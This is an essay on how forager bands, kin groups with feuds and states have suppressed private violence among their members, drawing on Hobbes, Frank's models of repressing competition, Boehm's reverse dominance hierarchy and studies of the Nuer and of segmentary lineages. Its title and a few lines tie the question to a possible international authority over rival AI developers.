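# How bands and states suppressed private violence, and whether an international authority could do the same for AI development

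## What it means for a group to suppress violence among its members

Pacification is the reduction of violence among people who live under a common authority. Members of forager bands have joined forces against bullies, kin groups have settled feuds by payment, and kings have taken private armies away from their nobles. The term covers only violence among the people under the authority, so a ruler who massacres half a province and then keeps the survivors from fighting one another has pacified it, and two pacified kingdoms may still go to war.

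Two bodies of theory try to explain how groups suppress violence among their members. The older comes from Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of a civil war. The other comes from evolutionary biologists, who study how cells came to form animals and insects came to form colonies. Both concern the suppression of internal competition, meaning any arrangement that stops members of a group from gaining at each other's expense, so that they do better only if the group does. Some writers on AI now want an international authority to suppress such competition among the developers of the most capable AI systems, who are based in rival states.

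### Why peaceable people strike first

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people are equal enough that the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies. Nobody is therefore strong enough to be safe, and everybody has some hope of taking what he wants. Hobbes draws three causes of quarrel from this. People fight for gain, which he calls competition, for safety, out of diffidence (an old word for distrust), and for reputation, sometimes over something as small as a smile, which he calls glory.

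Distrust is the main cause of violence in the argument, because it gives even people who want nothing from their neighbours a reason to attack them. A man who plants a field and builds a house has made something worth stealing, and he cannot tell which of his neighbours will come for it. Some people enjoy conquest and grow stronger with each victory, so a man who only defends himself will eventually face someone he cannot beat. His most reasonable course is "anticipation", which means mastering as many others as he can, by force or trickery, until nobody is left who could threaten him. His neighbours can reason the same way about him, which gives him another reason to fear them.

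Hobbes counts a known readiness to fight as war, even when nobody is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. This readiness ruins people because nobody will farm, build or trade if they can't count on keeping the result.

Hobbes offers thin evidence. He points out that people lock their doors and chests even where there are laws and armed officers, that many peoples in America had no government beyond the family, and that civil war shows what becomes of a country that loses its ruler. He also concedes that the whole world was never in this condition at once. Locked doors are evidence of distrust, but Hobbes had no figures on how often people without a government killed each other.

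### A game between two neighbours

Hobbes makes this argument without mathematics, but a small game shows its structure. Two neighbours each choose whether to keep the peace or attack. The table gives the first neighbour's payoffs.

| | Second neighbour keeps the peace | Second neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps the peace | 3 | 0 |
| First attacks | 4 | 1 |

The first neighbour gets 1 more by attacking, whatever the second does. If the second keeps the peace, the first gets 4 instead of 3, and if the second attacks, the first gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for the second neighbour, so both attack and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if neither had attacked. Promising to keep the peace does not help, because each still gets 1 more by breaking the promise. Hobbes wrote in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, that "covenants, without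 the sword, are but words".

Suppose an authority catches an attacker with probability p and imposes a penalty F. The average penalty for attacking is pF, so an attack yields 4 − pF against a peaceful neighbour and 1 − pF against a hostile one. Peace is the better choice against a peaceful neighbour if 3 > 4 − pF, and against a hostile one if 0 > 1 − pF. Both conditions reduce to pF > 1, so the penalty must exceed 4 if the authority catches one attacker in four, or 2 if it catches half of them. When pF is above 1, each side does best by keeping the peace no matter what the other does, and both get 3. The authority can tax each neighbour for this protection, and both will still be better off than they were at war if the tax is below 2.

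A penalty below the threshold does not deter these two. Hobbes makes this point in chapter 28 of *Leviathan*, "Of Punishments, and Rewards," where he calls a harm smaller than the gain from a crime the "price" of the crime rather than a punishment.

In this game, each neighbour would attack even someone he knew to be harmless, which describes Hobbes's greedy man better than his frightened one. To model the frightened man, we can lower the payoff for attacking a peaceful neighbour from 4 to 2. He now prefers peace with a peaceful neighbour (3 against 2), though he would still rather fight than be a victim (1 against 0). If he thinks his neighbour will attack with probability q, peace is worth 3(1 − q) to him and attacking is worth 2(1 − q) + q. He therefore attacks when q is more than one half, and he does so only because he fears being attacked.

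The same threshold holds for him, since peace is his best choice at every value of q once pF exceeds 1. But a weaker authority can also restrain him. With pF at 0.5, he keeps the peace unless he thinks an attack is more than 75% likely. How much force a common power needs therefore depends on whether its subjects are mostly greedy or mostly afraid of each other.

### Agreement and conquest

The game assumes an authority that can find attackers and is strong enough to hurt them. Hobbes thought small or temporary arrangements could not provide one. In a small group, a few extra men on one side decide the fight, which encourages people to start one. An alliance for a single war breaks up when the enemy is gone. People therefore need a permanent power over a large number of them, and Hobbes describes two ways to establish one.

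Hobbes describes two ways to establish a commonwealth, which he also calls a "Leviathan". In the first, each person agrees to hand over the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. Hobbes calls the result a commonwealth by institution. In the second, a victor spares the defeated in return for obedience, which creates a commonwealth by acquisition. According to chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, people act out of fear in both cases, but those who choose a sovereign fear one another, while those who submit to a conqueror fear him. Hobbes sees no other difference between the two. Either sovereign makes the laws, judges disputes and decides on war and peace, and his subjects may not punish him.

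The obvious objection to a power strong enough to punish everybody is that it could also rob everybody. Hobbes answers that perpetual war would be worse, and that anyone who wants to limit the sovereign must submit to a greater power that can do the limiting. This is a good reply to people who want no government but a poor one to people who want a limited government, since it assumes that only a second sovereign could hold the first in check. In the game, subjects gain only while the authority takes less than 2 from each of them, and the rules don't prevent it from taking more. The rules also don't prevent one sovereign from attacking another, a gap that Hobbes noticed and thought tolerable.

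### Weber's definition and Carneiro's objection

The standard definition of such a power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defines a state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Other people may still use force, but only so far as the state permits. A shop's security guard, for example, can hold a thief because the law lets him.

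Robert Carneiro, an anthropologist known for his theory of how the first states arose, thought this definition left out too many states. *The State as a Socio-Evolutionary Response* (Rozov 2025) quotes his objection, which he published in 2012. The laws of several Anglo-Saxon kingdoms allowed self-help for certain offences, meaning that people could enforce their own claims because no third party would do it. Carneiro believed the same was true of Tahiti. He wanted to count these kingdoms as states. His own 1981 definition requires an independent political unit of many communities, with a central government that can draft people for war or work, collect taxes, and make and enforce laws.

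Rozov replies, fairly, that a ruler with a monopoly on violence can delegate its use, and Weber's wording already allows for this. But a king who wrote a custom of revenge into his code was delegating only if he could have withdrawn the permission and stopped the practice.

A better defence of Weber is that he was defining the state of his own day. He said in the same lecture that in the past all sorts of institutions, beginning with the kin group, had used force as a normal thing. On this reading, the Anglo-Saxon kingdoms were polities whose monopoly on force was still incomplete. The two definitions are then reasonably compatible, since Carneiro's describes what early rulers could already do and Weber's describes what some of their successors achieved. Rozov adds that rulers without superior force could not have taxed or drafted anyone for long.

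Classical Athens is a harder case for both. Rozov reports Moshe Berent's argument that Athens was not a state, because volunteers brought cases to court, private persons sometimes carried out the judgments, and no separate body of enforcers had authority over the citizens. Whether or not Athens counts as a state, a community can evidently have courts and laws without leaving the use of force to specialists.

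### Repression of competition in biology

Hobbes expected readers to ask why people need a sovereign when bees and ants live together without one. He gives six answers in Chapter 17. The most important is that the common good is the same as the private good among these creatures, so they agree naturally. Human agreement is artificial and needs a common power to make it last.

Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers find and remove these eggs. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) explains this behaviour by relatedness, a measure of how much more likely than chance two individuals are to carry the same genes. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2. Her relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/4 + 1/(2n), where n is the effective number of males the queen has mated with. Honeybee queens mate many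 times, and when n is greater than 2, a worker is more closely related to her brothers than to her nephews, so she passes on more of her own genes by destroying her sisters' eggs.

The first case biologists understood in these terms is inside the cell. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes of each pair normally have an equal chance of getting in, so a gene cannot spread by displacing its partner. It leaves more copies only if the whole animal has more offspring. Frank states the general principle that individuals who cannot compete with their neighbours can gain only by making the group more productive.

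Frank's model of the principle has two quantities. One is z, the effort an individual puts into taking resources from its neighbours. The other is a, the share of competition that the group represses. Leaving out the costs of policing and of competing, an individual's success w is

w = [a + (1 − a)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − a)z̄]

where z̄ is the average effort in the group. The first bracket is the individual's slice of the group's resources: the group divides a share a equally, and individuals get the rest in proportion to their effort. The second bracket is the group's output, which falls with all the selfish effort that escapes repression.

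A more selfish individual thus gets a larger slice of a smaller cake. How much smaller depends on its relatedness to its group, r, because relatives tend to behave alike and an individual with selfish relatives lives in a selfish group. Effort settles where the two effects cancel, at z* = (1 − r)/(r + (1 − a)(1 − r)). The part that escapes repression is

(1 − a)(1 − r)/(r + (1 − a)(1 − r))

and the group's output is 1 minus this. The table gives the results for r = 0.1, which in Frank's accounting is the value for a group of ten unrelated individuals.

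| Share repressed (a) | Total selfish effort | Effort that escapes repression | Group output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 8.26 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Repressing nine tenths of the competition raises output from 0.10 to about 0.53, but repressing half of it achieves very little because individuals respond by competing harder. Total selfish effort rises as repression tightens, at least when competing does individuals no harm. If it harms them enough, strong repression can reduce the total. Frank compares a strongly policed population to a deep-sea fish that bursts when brought to the surface, because if the policing suddenly stops, the effort that had gone into evading it wrecks the group.

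Enforcers lose an amount c by policing. In the version of the model where members lose nothing by competing, policing spreads from nothing when r < 1 − c, so groups of strangers take it up more readily than families do. Families already restrain themselves, whereas in a group with low r and no policing, everyone does so badly that a would-be enforcer has little to lose and much to gain. Frank also finds that when some members are stronger than others, they lose proportionally less by enforcing, and "the well endowed take over social control".

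Policing among equals roughly resembles Hobbes's route of covenant, and Frank's models of domestication, in which a host organism blocks competition among the microbes living inside it, roughly resemble his route of conquest. The resemblance is only structural. Frank's quantities change through natural selection over generations, while a parliament can change a law far more quickly, so the numbers in the table are not estimates for human societies.

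### The dispute over humans

A major evolutionary transition occurs when units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who made the idea famous in 1995, counted human language as one because it was a new way of passing on information. In an essay for ProSocial World, the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson argues that they should have gone further and counted human evolution itself as a major transition. In his view, it began when our ancestors suppressed bullying inside their groups, which made competition between groups a stronger force than competition within them. He grants that the transition is incomplete, and uses Peter Richerson's phrase "crude superorganisms" for human groups.

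West, Fisher and colleagues disagree in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2015). For a major transition, they require that members can no longer reproduce outside the group and that conflict inside it is negligible. In their view, humans meet neither condition.

West and colleagues also doubt that active repression contributed much to the transitions that did occur within a species. Multicellular organisms arose from clones, and insect colonies with permanent castes arose from families with one faithful pair of parents, so there was already little competition to repress. Complete repression is also hard to evolve, because additional policing tends to bring less and less benefit. They make an exception for egg-eating and similar policing among bees, ants and wasps.

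Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, partly defends the older view. He accepts that there was no conflict to resolve when cells first formed bodies, but says this was only because earlier transitions had already brought conflicts among genes under control. He argues that insect families, by contrast, had conflicts from the start, since a daughter may do better by replacing the queen than by serving her.

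For human societies, the label matters less than why West and colleagues don't give repression a large role. Close kinship limited conflict within bodies and hives, but it cannot do the same among thousands of mostly unrelated people. Such people need something like Frank's policing to stop them from preying on each other, and West and colleagues give some reason to expect this policing to stay partial. Wilson's evidence that humans suppressed such conflict long before there were states comes mainly from the fierce equality of living hunter-gatherers.

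## Forager bands: coalitions against would-be dominators

The best known of these hunter-gatherers are the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, who call themselves the Ju/'hoansi. When one of their hunters kills a large animal, the others insult the meat. Richard Lee, an anthropologist who began living among them in the 1960s, asked an elder why. The elder told him that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to see everyone else as his inferior, and that "someday his pride will make him kill somebody". The elder said they call the hunter's meat worthless to cool his heart and make him gentle.

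Most anthropologists had explained this kind of equality by circumstances, such as the difficulty of getting rich when you have to carry everything you own. Christopher Boehm, in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), argued that people like the elder keep their societies equal on purpose. He reasoned that no one environment can be producing equality, because it occurs in a wide variety of them. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*, he credits earlier work by Lee and by James Woodburn, who had traced the equality of three African hunter-gatherer societies to their members' intentions.

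### The weak on top

Boehm calls such a society a reverse dominance hierarchy. In an ordinary hierarchy, such as a group of chimpanzees, a few strong individuals dominate the rest. A reverse one is still a hierarchy, but in it "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong", as Boehm writes in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). They unite against any upstart, meaning anyone who tries to dominate them.

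Boehm thinks people inherited two conflicting tendencies from an ape ancestor: they like to dominate and they resent being dominated. Undated teaching notes on Boehm from SIUE, a university in Illinois, summarize the result as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated". Only one or two members of a band can hope to be its master. The best the others can hope for is a band with no master, and because they are the majority, equality can arise even among people who would all like to be in charge.

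Boehm says this equality often applies to men more than to women, and that it concerns relations outside the family. A husband who bullied his wife would not necessarily have faced a coalition.

To support the thesis, Boehm surveyed reports on 48 societies, from small foraging bands to settled chiefdoms, looking for ways followers controlled their leaders. He admits in his preface that the project had to rely on "slim ethnographic evidence". Few of the visitors who wrote these reports had set out to study how people restrain their leaders. Boehm adds that the control may be hard to see, because a leader who knows he is being watched gives his followers no reason to act. He may be right, but this makes the thesis harder to test, because bands that keep putting upstarts down and bands that never seem to need to would both count as support.

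### From ridicule to execution

The mildest sanctions in the survey are cool greetings, criticism and ridicule. If a leader gives orders, people may ignore them or do the opposite. They may then shun him, or the whole band may move away and leave him behind. In the worst cases they expel or kill him. The milder sanctions presumably stop most upstarts, because someone who depends on his neighbours for food and company has good reason to care what they say about him.

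In a 2005 study, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner tested how this works in daily life by analysing 308 conversations she had recorded among the Ju/'hoansi in the 1970s and 1990s. More than half contained criticism of somebody, and praise was much rarer. People complained about stinginess, laziness and troublemaking as well as big-shot behaviour. They often began with jokes and mockery, and several people usually joined in, so no single critic bore all of the target's anger. Only a handful of cases ended in violence. The Ju/'hoansi in her records policed one another constantly and at little risk to each critic, though much of what they policed had little to do with domination.

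When talk fails, a band can kill the offender, as in a case Lee recorded. A man named /Twi (the slash stands for a click) had already killed at least two people, and the others agreed that he had to die. One of them ambushed him near the camp and shot him in the hip with a poisoned arrow. The poison works slowly, so /Twi could still fight. He stabbed a woman in the face with a spear and shot her husband when he came to help her. Nobody took /Twi's side. When he was too weak to resist, the men fired poisoned arrows into him until, as one person told Lee, he looked like a porcupine. Afterwards both men and women walked up and drove spears into the corpse.

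The stabbing made everyone a party to the killing, and it probably also protected the man who had shot first, since /Twi's relatives could hardly take revenge on the whole camp. The coalition outnumbered /Twi and took him by surprise, but two of its members were still wounded. The case is good evidence that a band without a chief can carry out an execution. It is weaker evidence that bands execute people for domineering, because /Twi was a killer and the coalition acted only after at least two people were dead.

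### Weapons and language

Chimpanzees form coalitions too, and subordinates sometimes use them to bring down a dominant male, but another male usually takes his place. Human coalitions can keep the top position empty, and Boehm attributes much of this difference to weapons and language.

When no one has weapons, a very strong man is dangerous even to several attackers, and the first to attack him is likely to be badly hurt. Spears and arrows reduce the advantage of size because a weak man can use them to kill a strong one from a distance or while he sleeps. Boehm thinks this ability to kill one another helped foragers live without a ruler, whereas Hobbes thought it made one necessary.

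Language lets people coordinate against a bully. Ten people may each resent the bully, but none of them will act without knowing that the other nine agree. They can find out by gossiping while the bully is out of earshot. Language also lets them agree in advance on what counts as bullying, so that they all react to the same act. Boehm thinks this kind of shared morality was indispensable and may have appeared at the same time as egalitarian society.

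### Why a bystander would step in

A coalition needs people who will take risks for others. In 2012 the mathematical biologist Sergey Gavrilets published a model of how this willingness could evolve. In the model, group members differ in fighting ability, and the stronger ones take resources from the weaker and have more offspring. Gavrilets found that, under fairly general conditions, a third member benefits if somebody prevents the theft, even though the resources weren't his.

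A simpler example than his shows how this can happen. Suppose four members hold 2 units of food each, and each has offspring in proportion to a score, which is the square of the food he holds. Everyone has a score of 4 out of a total of 16, or 25% of the next generation. If a bully takes 1 unit from a victim, the bully's score rises to 9, the victim's falls to 1, and the total becomes 18. A bystander's score is still 4, but his share falls to 22%. In a group of twenty, the same theft would reduce a bystander's share only from 5% to about 4.9%, so people in small groups have more reason to interfere. The example depends on extra food being worth more to those who already have a lot. If offspring rose in proportion to food, the bystander would lose nothing.

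Helping the victim must also bring the bystander more benefit than harm. Gavrilets found that the instinct to help evolves only if coalitions are very effective against bullies, and that inequality in the group then falls dramatically. This fits with Boehm's emphasis on weapons, which would have made it easier for two people to beat one. In Frank's models, the strongest members take over the policing. Gavrilets's result suggests how a group of equals could prevent this, because individual strength matters little if coalitions beat individuals easily enough. The model establishes that such an instinct could have spread, but not when it spread or how effective early coalitions were.

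### Did executions change human nature?

The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks coalitions made humans less quick to anger. In his 2019 book *The Goodness Paradox*, he distinguishes reactive aggression, the hot-headed response to a threat or an insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned. People show far less reactive aggression than chimpanzees, which by his estimate attack members of their own community hundreds of times as often as people do. In his account, bands killed the men who could not control their tempers. These men left fewer descendants, so the tendency to fly into a rage declined over several hundred thousand years.

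He supports this with anatomy. Compared with earlier humans, *Homo sapiens* has a smaller face and less difference between the sexes, and some of these changes resemble those that separate dogs from wolves. But diet, climate or women's choice of mates could also have changed faces and bodies, and nobody has direct evidence of how often bands executed people in the Pleistocene, the ice-age epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. Also, an execution removes a man's genes only to the extent that it prevents him or his relatives from having children, and a violent man might have had several before his band killed him.

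If Wrangham is right, his mechanism would have done little to reduce planned killing, because the executions were themselves planned, and selection favoured people who were good at planning them or at least good at avoiding execution.

Boehm also makes the more ambitious claim that by holding down bullies and free-riders, bands allowed selection between groups to favour genes for altruism. He concedes that he has "no smoking gun" for this, but his political thesis does not depend on it. Ryan Earley, who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2000), found the evolutionary argument logical but thought it needed more debate.

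### Coalition, economy or the freedom to leave

David Erdal and Andrew Whiten replied to Boehm in 1994 that equality does not require the group to dominate anybody. Each person can refuse to be dominated, with help if it is available, and watch whether others are getting more than their share. They called this counter-dominance. In their view, Boehm had mistaken many separate acts of resistance for collective rule by the weak.

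Woodburn offered an economic explanation for why such resisters could succeed. He distinguished immediate-return foragers, who eat what they obtain within a short time, from delayed-return foragers, who invest work in things that benefit them later, such as stored food. In a delayed-return society, some people own what others need, and men may control whom their female relatives marry. A bully in an immediate-return society has much less leverage over others. *The Evolution of Equality* (McCall and Widerquist 2015) lists seven features that Woodburn found in such societies, including movement between groups and roughly equal access to food, tools and weapons. These conditions allow people to leave a would-be dominator, taking their weapons with them, and join relatives in another camp.

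A recent study bears on all three views. In *Fiercely Egalitarian*, Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025) analysed 666 observations from ethnographies of four African hunter-gatherer groups. The groups are unlikely to share recent ancestry, so they probably did not inherit their customs from the same source. In the three groups closer to Woodburn's immediate-return type, people formed coalitions with a shared moral outlook to suppress hierarchical behaviour, as Boehm would expect. They also moved away from trouble and guarded their personal autonomy, which fits Erdal and Whiten's view. The one group closer to the delayed-return type used fewer levelling mechanisms, which fits Woodburn's view, though a single group is weak evidence.

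These explanations are more compatible than the disagreements between their proponents suggest. Woodburn's conditions leave little to gain from domination and make it easy to resist, and coalitions deal with the men who try it anyway. Where a family owns the stored food, people must risk going hungry to organise against it.

McCall and Widerquist add that foragers vary in how hard they work at equality. Following Susan Kent, they distinguish weak egalitarianism, where differences of rank and wealth are small, from strong egalitarianism, where people strictly enforce sharing and modesty and hold rituals to relieve the resulting tension. They attribute the strong kind to risk. A Ju/'hoansi hunter often comes home with nothing, and in a drought food may run short across his whole territory, so people keep exchanging gifts with partners elsewhere who can take them in. Risk doesn't easily explain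 why the best hunters give away more than they ever get back. They may be showing off to potential mates, as some anthropologists believe, or their neighbours may not let them keep the meat.

The Ju/'hoansi are at the strong extreme of this scale. They are unusually strict about equality, so Lee's and Wiessner's evidence about them is a poor guide to foragers in general.

### Were most early foragers equal?

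Boehm, following the anthropologist Bruce Knauft, believes that people lived as equals for thousands of generations until about 12,000 years ago. On this view, political hierarchy followed a U-shaped curve. It was high among our ape ancestors, low among foragers, and high again in the chiefdoms and kingdoms of roughly the last five thousand years.

Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki disputed the low part of the curve in 2022. According to Thomson and colleagues, Singh and Glowacki argue that recent foragers are a bad sample of ancient ones, because many of them live on poor land that farmers did not want and trade with those farmers. Before farming, people would also have lived along rich coasts and rivers, where they could settle and store food. Singh and Glowacki therefore expect that some ancient foragers were settled and ranked, while others were mobile and equal. McCall and Widerquist also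 accept that inequality arose among foragers in several places before agriculture, and that contact with farmers did not cause it.

Thomson and colleagues first searched a worldwide ethnographic database, which returned 1,280 paragraphs on 73 hunter-gatherer cultures. In the first 400 paragraphs, they found little mention of equality and much more description of hierarchy, though they noted that their search terms may have skewed this result. They then turned to African groups, which looked the most consistently egalitarian. Because they selected cases this way, their study is good evidence of how some foragers stay equal, but it was not designed to show how many did.

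There is much better evidence that some bands without chiefs or police have kept bullies down by acting together than that nearly all early humans lived in reverse dominance hierarchies. I would not put much weight on the broader claim, but the narrower one is enough to show that people can suppress domination without a central authority.

### A band can stop bullies and still have many killings

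In a later article, Boehm describes the band as a "macro-coalition" that protects its members from predatory individuals and the group from the disruption caused by disputes. Bands seem to have been much better at protecting against predatory individuals than against disputes. According to the SIUE notes, the homicide rate in these egalitarian societies is as high as in some American inner cities, and the usual motives are adultery and revenge. Lee collected accounts of 22 killings that took place between 1920 and 1955 among the !Kung, in a population of no more than a few thousand.

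One reason is that the poisoned arrows that let the weak kill a tyrant also let a jealous husband kill his rival, and since every man hunts, nobody can disarm him. The SIUE notes also cite the absence of strong leaders, which levelling is meant to achieve, so no one in the band has the standing to order two armed men to stop fighting.

The incentives also differ. Everybody has a reason to join against a bully, because he threatens them all. A man who kills his wife's lover may be no danger to anyone else, and neighbours who intervened could get hurt. The bystander in the simple example above lost out because the bully grew stronger at someone else's expense, but he has no such reason to risk his life over another couple's marriage. /Twi's neighbours united against him only once he had become a danger to the whole camp.

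Levelling may still prevent some killings. Ridicule may stop some quarrels early, as the elder told Lee, and Woodburn observed that people often end a dispute by moving to different camps. Nobody knows how many more would have died if the Ju/'hoansi had left their upstarts alone. But a people can evidently be as strict about equality as any on record and still lose many of its members to private violence. After most of these killings, the band took no collective action and left the dead man's relatives to decide whether to take revenge.

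## Feud, arbitration and private enforcement in societies without a state

Relatives faced the same decision in much larger societies of herders and farmers that also had no ruler. Many of these societies had rules about who could take revenge, whom they could target, and what payment would settle the matter. A feud is a series of revenge killings between groups that follows such rules and can end in payment.

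The standard example is the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan. In *The Nuer* (1940), the British anthropologist Evans-Pritchard wrote that in a year among them he never heard anyone bring a case before a judge or tribunal. People rarely got redress except by force or the threat of it.

### A killing and its price

A Nuer who had killed a man went at once to the home of a leopard-skin chief, a ritual expert. The killer could not eat or drink until the chief had cut his arm with a fishing spear to let out the dead man's blood, which Nuer believed had entered him. He then stayed with the chief, because nobody was allowed to shed blood in the chief's homestead. The dead man's paternal kin kept watch and would spear him if he came out. They also had the right to kill the killer's close paternal relatives, but not his cousins in other lineages.

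The chief waited some weeks for tempers to cool. He found out what cattle the killer's family had, then asked the dead man's family to accept a payment of cattle, in theory forty to fifty head. The closest kin refused, because taking cattle for a kinsman's life was shameful. More distant relatives, who would get none of the cattle, urged them to agree. If the family held out, the chief rubbed ashes on the back of an ox, warned that many of them would die if they insisted on revenge, and raised his spear to kill the animal. One of the family would then seize his arm and accept.

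Evans-Pritchard compared Nuer negotiations over a killing to a game in which everybody knows the rules. The victim's family expected the chief to threaten them with a curse, and the threat allowed them to give way without dishonour. If they really meant to refuse, the chief would kill an ox and call on God to let them perish in their feud, but he had no men to send against them, and the killer remained a target. Evans-Pritchard never saw a chief utter a curse and attended only one such negotiation, under unusual circumstances, so he relied mostly on what Nuer told him.

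Once about twenty cattle had arrived, the two families held ceremonies of atonement, and the killer's relatives could go about in reasonable safety. The rest of the debt could take years to pay. The dead man's kin kept some of the cattle and used others to pay for a wife, whom they married to his name so that he would have heirs. They prayed that she would bear a son to avenge him. Even after full payment, men of the two families avoided each other at dances, where a shove could start the fighting again.

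The closer together two families lived, the more likely they were to settle a killing. If a man killed a paternal cousin, his family paid only about twenty cattle and the matter ended quickly. Neighbouring villages also settled, because they had to go on mixing and had many relatives in common. Larger sections of a tribe often left killings unpaid until the next big fight, and separate tribes offered each other no compensation at all. Evans-Pritchard thought people were just as angry with a neighbour who killed as with a stranger, but could not stay at war with the neighbour.

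Enforcing a claim also depended on strength. Evans-Pritchard wrote that "the club and the spear are the sanctions of rights." Kinsmen would back a man only if they thought he was in the right, which discouraged frivolous claims, but a man with few kinsmen had little hope of collecting on even a valid one.

### Gluckman's peace in the feud

In 1955 the anthropologist Max Gluckman used the Nuer to argue that ties between groups restrain feuds. A man owes loyalty to his paternal kin, but his wife comes from another group, his mother came from a third, and he may herd his cattle beside members of a fourth. When two of these groups quarrel, he has something to lose whichever side he takes. People in his position press for a settlement, which comes sooner when there are more of them.

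Among the Nuer, even food rules created this pressure. People at feud could not eat together or use the same dishes, on pain of death. Villagers ate in one another's homes, so a single killing disrupted visits between whole villages.

If Gluckman was right, feuds should be rarer where a man's loyalties are spread out than where all his male relatives live around him. Marriage customs allow a rough test. In many societies, sons stay at home and bring in wives, so brothers and paternal cousins live together and can quickly take up arms. Anthropologists call these men a fraternal interest group. In other societies, husbands move to their wives' homes, which scatters brothers.

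In a 1965 study of 50 societies, Keith and Charlotte Otterbein found more feuding in those with fraternal interest groups. A centralized government made little difference by itself. Centralized societies feuded less mainly when they were also fighting outsiders, perhaps because their leaders then had more reason to stop quarrels at home.

Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton used a larger worldwide sample in 1992 and found that roughly half of the societies considered vengeance by kin legitimate. This is evidence about norms, and vengeance may still be rare in a society that permits it.

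The Otterbeins' result supports Gluckman only in part. It suggests that having male kin live close together makes feuds more likely, but it does not show that marriages between groups make peace. In 1979 Gay Kang tested the claim about marriage and found no sign that groups that had to marry outsiders were more peaceful. Feuding may also lead male kin to live together, since men who expect to fight their neighbours have good reason to keep their sons at home.

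### Lineages that turn quarrels into wars

Kinship can also widen a quarrel. In a segmentary lineage, people trace descent from one founder, usually through the male line, and the lineage divides into branches and smaller sub-branches. Brothers unite against cousins, and brothers and cousins unite against more distant relatives. If two men from distant branches fight, everyone in both branches may have to join in.

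Moscona, Nunn and Robinson (2020), in *Segmentary Lineage Organization and Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa*, tested whether segmentary lineage organization leads to more conflict. They used older ethnographies to classify 145 African ethnic groups, 74 as segmentary and 71 as not, and counted violent political events in each group's traditional territory from 1997 to 2014. Segmentary groups had 104% to 116% more deadly incidents than non-segmentary groups in the same country, depending on which geographic and historical factors were controlled for.

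Since the groups might differ in some other way that causes conflict, the study also compared 68 pairs of neighbours in which only one group was segmentary. It divided the land within 60 km of each border into squares 10 km wide and tested whether conflict jumped at the border. Conflict was higher on the segmentary side, but only by 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations, against 0.33 to 0.62 in the comparison of whole groups. Much of the difference between these estimates probably arises because many people near a border live on the other group's side. Adjusting for this in places with survey data made the border estimates about 3.5 times as large.

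The paper also estimates the difference separately for incidents of different sizes, using a statistical model designed for counts. The ratios below are calculated from those estimates.

| Deaths in the incident | Incidents in segmentary groups, as a multiple of those in other groups |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| 1–10 | 3.1 |
| 11–100 | 3.8 |
| More than 100 | 9.5 |

The last figure is imprecise because such large incidents are rare, but the pattern would be expected if kin keep joining in. Retaliation fits this pattern too, since segmentary groups had about 4.9 times as many incidents between parties who had fought in the previous month, compared with 2.7 times as many other incidents. Conflicts also lasted longer in these groups, but the evidence that they started more often was weaker.

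Moscona and colleagues have good evidence that a lack of government is not the real cause. They counted a group as segmentary only if it had no central authority separate from its lineages, which could have confused the two explanations. But among neighbours of the same lineage type, the group with more levels of political hierarchy had no less conflict than the other. A better reason for caution is that many of the incidents were battles between rebels and modern governments, which are very different from a Nuer feud. However, Moscona and colleagues also found the same pattern in local fights within ethnic groups, which are more like a feud.

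The Nuer, Gluckman's favourite example, were a segmentary society, and the two arguments can both be true of them. Within a district, marriages and shared pasture gave many Nuer a reason to want peace. Further away these ties were few, and a man's lineage still determined which side he was on.

### When revenge deters and when it spirals

In the first section's game between two neighbours, an authority punished attackers. Without one, the victim's kin have to punish the killer themselves. They can do this if they know who he is, live near enough to reach him, and have enough men to make the threat believable. The killer's own relatives may also try to restrain him, since they could lose their cattle or their lives over what he does.

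But revenge is another killing, and somebody may avenge it. Suppose each killing provokes R further killings on average. The expected total, including the first killing, is then 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1. The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 5 when R is 0.8, and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and each round of revenge will on average be at least as large as the last until something reduces R.

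Compensation reduces R, because a family that accepts cattle gives up its revenge, at least for a while. A rule that only close kin may kill or be killed in revenge also reduces R. R rises when weapons can kill several people in one raid, or when groups are large and all their members have to fight.

A reliable threat of revenge by relatives deters killing, but it makes a second killing more likely if the first happens anyway. The Nuer partly avoided this problem by insisting on vengeance and then letting a chief talk them out of it. This arrangement depended on the two sides needing each other and being roughly equal in strength, since a powerful lineage had little to fear from a weak one and distant groups lost little by continuing to fight. Threats of sabotage between rival AI powers would involve the same trade-off between deterrence and escalation.

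### Guns among the Enga

The feuding system of the Enga, in highland Papua New Guinea, broke down and partly recovered, and the case is unusually well documented. Enga clans, of 350 to 1,000 members, had long fought small wars over insults, thefts and killings. From about 1850 they increasingly made peace by paying compensation in pigs and other valuables. By then they also had a reason to keep the peace, because an exchange network of some 60,000 people moved pigs between clans. Australian administrators suppressed the fighting from the 1950s, but it returned shortly before independence in 1975.

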